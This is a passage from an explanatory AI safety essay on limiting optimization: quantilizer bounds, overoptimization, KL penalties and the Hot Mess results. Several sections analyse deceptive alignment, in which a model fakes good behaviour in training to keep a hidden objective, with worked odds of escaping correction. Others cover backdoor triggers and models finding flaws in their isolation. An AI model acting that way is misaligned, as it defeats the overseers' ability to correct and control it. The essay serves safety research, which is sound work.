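Maxwell's objection is hard to answer for a model whose objective nobody can inspect. Krueger's approach is still clearly useful when developers can identify what a system should not influence and can score its work without relying on that, as with the recommender and its users' opinions. The approach is much harder to apply to an assistant that earns reward for completing tasks. To book a hotel room, the assistant has to get a clerk or a computer to reserve it, so its decision leads to reward only by influencing the things Krueger wanted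 to protect. If developers removed all reward that depends on this influence, the assistant would have no incentive to make the booking.

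## How much risk does a weakened optimizer leave?

Limits on lookahead, domain and incentives all leave some optimization in place, and an assistant that can book a hotel room still does a good deal of it. The benefit of these limits depends on how harm changes as an optimizer weakens. If harm falls smoothly, every reduction helps a little. But if harm disappears only below some threshold, developers could halve an optimizer's strength and gain nothing, though they would not need to weaken it further once it was below the threshold.

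### The quantilizer bound

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent whose potential for harm grows predictably with the strength of its optimization. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a program that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. An ordinary maximizer picks the plan with the highest score, even if that plan does something its designers never thought to forbid.

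Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a human trader, would choose each plan. It ranks the plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best 10%.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out why this limits harm. Let D(a) be the probability that the trader chooses plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the trader's plans and scales up the rest to fill the gap, so no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

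Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

If c(a) is the hidden cost of a plan, and no plan has a cost below zero, then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a) = E_D[c] / q

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the trader's. Suppose the trader's plans have an average hidden cost of 0.0001, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible.

| q | 1/q times the base cost | What the bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|
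| 1 (copies the trader) | 0.0001 | expected cost of at most 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | expected cost of at most 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | expected cost of at most 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | nothing |
| 0.000001 | 100 | nothing |

Each extra bit of optimization halves q and doubles the bound. At q = 0.0001, the bound reaches 1, which the cost can't exceed anyway, so it no longer guarantees anything.

The bound describes the worst case, and the actual risk depends on how highly the harmful plans score. Suppose one in 10,000 of the trader's plans causes a crash. If those plans score no better than the others, the quantilizer will cause a crash about once in 10,000 times at any q. If they score highest, it will do so once in 100 times at q = 0.01 and every time at q = 0.0001. Taylor proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee when developers don't know which case they are in.

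The proof also assumes that a plan's hidden effects are never good. Carey extends it to plans with hidden benefits of up to b, where the limit on the expected cost becomes

(k + (1 − q) b) / q

and k is the trader's average cost after subtracting those benefits. With k = 0.0001, q = 0.01 and b = 0.01, the limit rises from 0.01 to 1, so the guarantee disappears. The trader's plans may have looked cheap on average only because of benefits in the 99% that the quantilizer discards. If hidden benefits and harms could both be of any size, only copying the trader would carry a guarantee.

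The guarantee weakens quickly when a task has many steps. If an agent chooses each of six actions from the trader's top 10%, the whole sequence can be 10⁶ times as likely as it was for the trader. This is equivalent to q = 0.000001, which guarantees nothing in this example. To avoid this, the agent would have to rank complete plans and choose once.

### When a higher score stops helping

We can bound the harm and still not know whether stronger optimization is worth having. In an invented example, 9,000 of 10,000 possible plans are ordinary and worth 1, 990 are good and worth 5, and 10 exploit a mistake in the scoring. The exploits score 10 but are worth −100. Every other plan's score equals its worth.

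| Plans the agent picks from | Average score | Average real value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Top 10% | 5.05 | 3.95 |
| Top 1% | 5.5 | −5.5 |
| Top 0.1% | 10 | −100 |

The score rises with each row of the table, while the real value rises at first and then collapses. Researchers call this *overoptimization*. Here the best setting and a harmful one are only a factor of ten apart, so a developer who watched only the score would overshoot the best setting.

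Carey found a similar rise and fall in Hopper, a simulated robot that should move forward without falling. The measured reward was how far the robot leaned forward, and an agent that maximized lean fell over. Carey then trained small networks to imitate either all 3,835 human attempts or only those with the most lean. The network that imitated the top 1% did substantially better than the one that imitated all the attempts.

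In two other games, quantilizers did better than agents that maximized the measured reward but somewhat worse than plain imitation. One was a pinball game in which a player can run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Pinball was the only one of the three games for which the theory offered a guarantee. The theory did not predict well where the method would work best, though it did not strictly apply because the networks only approximated a quantilizer.

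Developers of language models often limit optimization in another way, by penalizing a model for moving too far from a reference model. The usual measure of distance, *KL divergence*, averages the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. Because it is an average, it can stay small while a rare output becomes far more common. Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer once in a billion responses and the trained model gives it once in a thousand. The answer is now a million times as likely, but the divergence is only about 0.013, the same as if a choice between two words had shifted from 50–50 to 58–42.

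A penalty on the average change in a model's probabilities can still let a rare answer become far more likely. This does little damage if scoring errors are always modest. An answer that scores 10 points too high adds only 0.01 to the average score when the model gives it once in a thousand times, so training only weakly favors it. But errors can be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous ones are rare but common enough to matter. If the answer scores a million points too high, giving it just as often adds 1,000 to the average score without being any more useful, and the penalty barely discourages it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would make the answer at most 100 times as likely, so if its probability started at one in a billion, it could rise only to one in ten million. A limit on how much each probability can grow is therefore safer than a limit on the average change.

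### From a wrong reward to a wrong mesa-objective

The quantilizer bound doesn't depend on what the score measures. If the maze agent chose its routes at random from the top 1% of a safe set, it would cause at most 100 times the expected harm of choosing at random from the whole set, even if it ranked the routes by redness. To this extent, Taylor's result applies to a mesa-objective as well as to a badly specified reward.

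Nobody chooses how a trained network searches for plans. Its base distribution consists of the plans its learned heuristics suggest, and training may have shaped those heuristics to serve the wrong objective. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to one reply in a discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought.

Developers can instead apply the method from outside the model, by drawing 1,000 answers from it and picking one at random from the ten best. This limits how much the selection adds to the risk, but the limit is relative to the risk already present in the model's answers. If the model contains a misaligned optimizer that acts on its objective in a certain situation, most of the 1,000 answers in that situation could be harmful.

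Overoptimization is also easier to notice when the reward is badly specified. Developers can compare the measured score with an independent check and stop when the two diverge, as the MONA researchers did with held-out tests. Such a check would not detect the maze agent's preference for red at any point during training. Harm might still grow smoothly with the agent's strength, but developers could not measure it until the doors changed color.

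### The conditions for deception

Deceptive alignment fits the threshold view better. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski breaks Hubinger's concept of it into five parts:

1. The model contains an optimizer.
2. Its objective differs from the training objective.
3. Its objective extends over many rounds of training.
4. It understands the training process and its own place in it.
5. It cooperates with training in order to preserve its objective.

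The last part makes sense for the model only if it expects the threat of modification to end.

Deception requires all five conditions at once, so removing any one is enough to prevent it, however strong the optimizer is. Preventing mesa-optimization completely would remove the first condition, and successful inner alignment would remove the second. A truly short-sighted objective lacks the third. Restricting what a model learns could remove the fourth, and LCDT would remove the fifth by making the model assume that its behavior can't affect its developers' decisions. A partial measure can therefore stop deception without eliminating search. But it may not prevent simpler failures, since the maze agent needs only the first two conditions to walk to the wrong object.

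Removing a condition reliably means keeping it absent in every situation, including untested ones. This gets harder as models become more capable if the condition's absence depends on the model's ignorance. A model that forecasts technology stocks needs news about AI, and this news might help it infer how its developers are training it. Even without news, a capable enough model might infer something about its training from the kinds of tasks it keeps receiving. The third condition is a better one to remove, because an objective that covers only the present run would stay short-sighted no matter how much the model learned, though behavioral tests can't confirm that the condition is gone.

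Developers might try to hide when training ends. In the earlier grid example, the agent runs five times and training can correct it after either of the first two runs. Suppose it can't tell which run it is in, so it goes to its preferred corner B with the same probability p every time. The expected number of visits to B is

p + p(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)²

The agent reaches B most often at p = 5/9, averaging 1.13 times, compared with three times if it knows when training ends. At that value, it also reveals its goal during training about 80% of the time. Hiding the end of training therefore helps a lot in this example, but about one agent in five still finishes training with its objective intact.

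A measure also has to work before deception starts, because a deceptive model will behave well in training and leave little to correct. Demski suggests that it may already be too late when training begins. Researchers can train a network to behave normally on ordinary examples and badly when a hidden trigger appears. According to some versions of the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, training mostly finds useful circuits that already exist in a network's random starting state. If so, the circuit behind the bad behavior may already be there too, and ordinary training would not select against it. Demski first saw this as an argument against such versions of the hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly, but later became less sure.

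One commenter replied that a trace of deception should not matter, because a model has to be fairly good at deceiving before it gains anything. The commenter gave the example of friends who lied so badly that it wasn't worth trying. On this view, training could remove weak deception before it became skilled enough to be useful. Demski agreed but pointed out that this threshold of skill, which nobody has measured, would differ between training methods.

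### Chance in training

Training starts from random numbers and processes its data in a random order, so two runs with the same incentives can produce different models. In 2020, Maxwell argued that if a search with the wrong objective lies close to the intended one, developers are liable to stumble on it even when the incentives favor the other. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a measure that usually works. If each training run has a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous optimizer, the chance that at least one of 1,000 runs does so is

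1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

To keep the total below 1%, the risk per run would have to be about one in 100,000.

However, developers don't release every model they train. If tests catch 90% of the dangerous ones, the chance that at least one gets past the tests falls to about 9.5%. But tests are least likely to catch deceptive models, which matter most, so 90% may be too optimistic for them.

The calculation also assumes that runs fail independently. Runs often share data, rewards and design, so a mistake in one of these could affect nearly every run. The average risk might then be 0.1% because there is one chance in a thousand that almost every run is dangerous. In that case, more runs would add little to the chance of failure, but a failure would be much worse because it would affect almost all of them.

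The possibility of a chance failure doesn't favor complete prevention over partial suppression, because a method meant to prevent every mesa-optimizer could also fail in one run in a thousand. The choice depends on how bad the failures are, and Maxwell thought that this favored weakening search over shaping goals.

### Is the wrong goal closer than incompetence?

Maxwell reasoned that a competent optimizer with the right goal probably resembles a competent optimizer with a slightly wrong goal more than it resembles an incompetent one. Developers who aim for competence and the right goal could easily end up with a competent optimizer whose goal is only nearly right. This would happen if training produced competence before the right goal, and even running such a model during training could be dangerous. Developers who try to detect search or deprive it of computation may also fail, but they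 would probably produce an incompetent optimizer and run it a few times, which is less dangerous.

This is the best argument for weakening search as a safeguard against failures in everything else. But distance alone doesn't determine where training goes. Almost every training step rewards competence, so training can cover a long distance in that direction. If every door in training is red, however, training doesn't reward changing a preference for red into a preference for doors, even if the two are close. An incompetent optimizer may therefore become competent quickly, despite starting far from competence.

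In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to imitate an optimizer in a simple setting. They tested whether the networks would learn the right target before they learned to pursue it reliably.

The optimizer's task was to find the lowest point of a four-dimensional mathematical valley that curved 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. The researchers wrote an ordinary program that moved downhill by a fixed distance at each step, and recorded 20,000 runs of 4,096 steps each. Networks with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters learned to predict the next step from the current position, with every number written out as digits. In the test, each network took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, using its own output to work out each new position.

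Hägele and colleagues divided the remaining error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the average result lies from the target, and *variance* is how widely the results scatter around their average. If a network should end at 0 but its results average 3 with a variance of 16, the mean squared error is 3² + 16 = 25. The researchers call the share that comes from variance, here 64%, *error-incoherence*.

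Larger networks reduced both kinds of error, but they reduced bias much faster. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps, which is the opposite of the order Maxwell feared. But the data included the right direction at every position, so there was no equivalent of the red doors and no second objective that fit equally well. The networks also only had to copy an optimizer's steps, which they could do without comparing options internally.

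### Do capable models fail coherently?

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues made similar measurements on then-current language models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. They gave the models science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually repeating each one at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Models often reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent.

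Model size had no such clear effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and slightly less consistent ones on the hardest, though the researchers describe this last trend as noisy. In a summary of the work, they say future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

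RobertM objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the ratio doesn't measure what matters. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent even though it would hardly ever fail, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also points out that the small networks in the valley experiment missed the target because they lacked ability, so their bias isn't evidence of what a capable model with a different goal would do. He thinks the Hot Mess paper largely assumes away models that scheme deceptively.

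In a reply, the paper's side accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different fixes.

Inconsistency makes it harder for a model to hide its objective throughout training. Suppose a deceptive model has to avoid revealing its objective on 10,000 occasions, and that training corrects it the first time it slips. If it slips once in 1,000 occasions on average, its chance of getting through is about 0.005%. If it slips a tenth as often, the chance rises to 37%, and if it slips a hundredth as often, to 90%. Real training is less strict, since it makes only a small change after each mistake, and that change might teach the model to hide its objective better.

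When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers while the bias stayed the same. They caution that this is impractical for agents whose actions can't be undone, but they expect other kinds of error correction to work similarly. Developers are trying to remove the inconsistency they measured for ordinary reasons, so it would be unwise to count on it as a safeguard.

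The paper also divides bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the training objective's departure from what people intended. If greater capability drives the first kind of bias and the variance toward zero, most of the remaining error will come from the second kind. Hägele and colleagues therefore want more work on reward hacking and badly specified goals. Their argument gives no reassurance about a mesa-objective that matches the training objective on every test but differs elsewhere, because the measured bias would be zero.

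### Optimizers that build other optimizers

A weakened optimizer may also create another optimizer. Maxwell raised this possibility in 2020, and *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* illustrates it with a maze whose exit is always at position (10, 10). Training may produce an agent whose goal is to reach that position rather than to find the exit. The agent might then create a route-finder whose goal is to get as far from the start as possible. If (10, 10) is the farthest corner, all three goals lead to the same place. In a 20-by-20 maze with its exit at (5, 5), the training goal leads to (5, 5), the agent's goal to (10, 10), and the route-finder's goal to (20, 20).

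According to the essay, a network is very unlikely to build a second optimizer within a single pass through its layers. This is more plausible if people let a model write and run its own programs, as the developers of coding agents now do. An optimizer with little competence could not build another, and a highly competent one could presumably build one that shared its goal. The danger comes from a model that is competent enough to create an optimizer but not to control it.

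Partial suppression could therefore backfire, because weakening a highly competent optimizer might move it into the dangerous middle range. The essay concluded that developers should prevent mesa-optimization entirely. Commenters objected that developers would build systems with internal optimization anyway, because systems without it would be much less powerful. One suggested teaching each model a method for aligning any optimizers it creates and for passing the method on to them. The essay's author thought this might work one day but worried that a model partway through training could apply the method badly. The commenter replied that avoiding all mesa-optimization didn't look much easier.

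In 2023, the author added a note to the essay, calling it confused. The author no longer saw avoiding mesa-optimizers as a coherent aim, and thought it sounded like never building powerful AI. The author withdrew the recommendation to prevent mesa-optimization completely, but gave no reason to think that the middle range is safe. A developer can restrict the model's ability to run programs or train other models, which reduces this particular risk without weakening the model further.

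### Combining measures

Since each measure can fail, developers will probably use several. Suppose a dangerous model gets past each of three measures 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, it gets past all three with a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. If the measures always fail together, the probability is still 10%, and the second and third add nothing.

Even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit. Suppose each of the three measures misses 10% of cases overall. If they fail independently, all three fail in 0.1% of cases. If a single cause defeats all three in 1% of cases and they otherwise fail independently, all three fail in about 1.1%. If the shared cause is present in 5% of cases, all three fail in about 5%.

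Deception can make several safeguards fail together. Myopic training, removing incentives and filtering data look different, but developers judge all three partly by how the model behaves, and a deceptive model can fake good behavior.

Safety measures that rely on different things should fail together less often. Running a model on an isolated computer limits what it can do, whether or not training gave it the right objective. Filtering the training data limits what the model knows at the start, and picking at random from its better answers limits how much risk the extra selection adds. Against deception, it would help to target different conditions on Demski's list, such as long-term objectives and knowledge of the training process, because a deceptive model needs both.

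Several safety measures can weaken at once as models become more capable. A more capable model may infer facts that its developers filtered out, plan further ahead in its written reasoning and find flaws in the software that isolates it. So if developers measure a 10% failure rate on one model and find evidence that the failures were independent, both findings are weak evidence about its successor.
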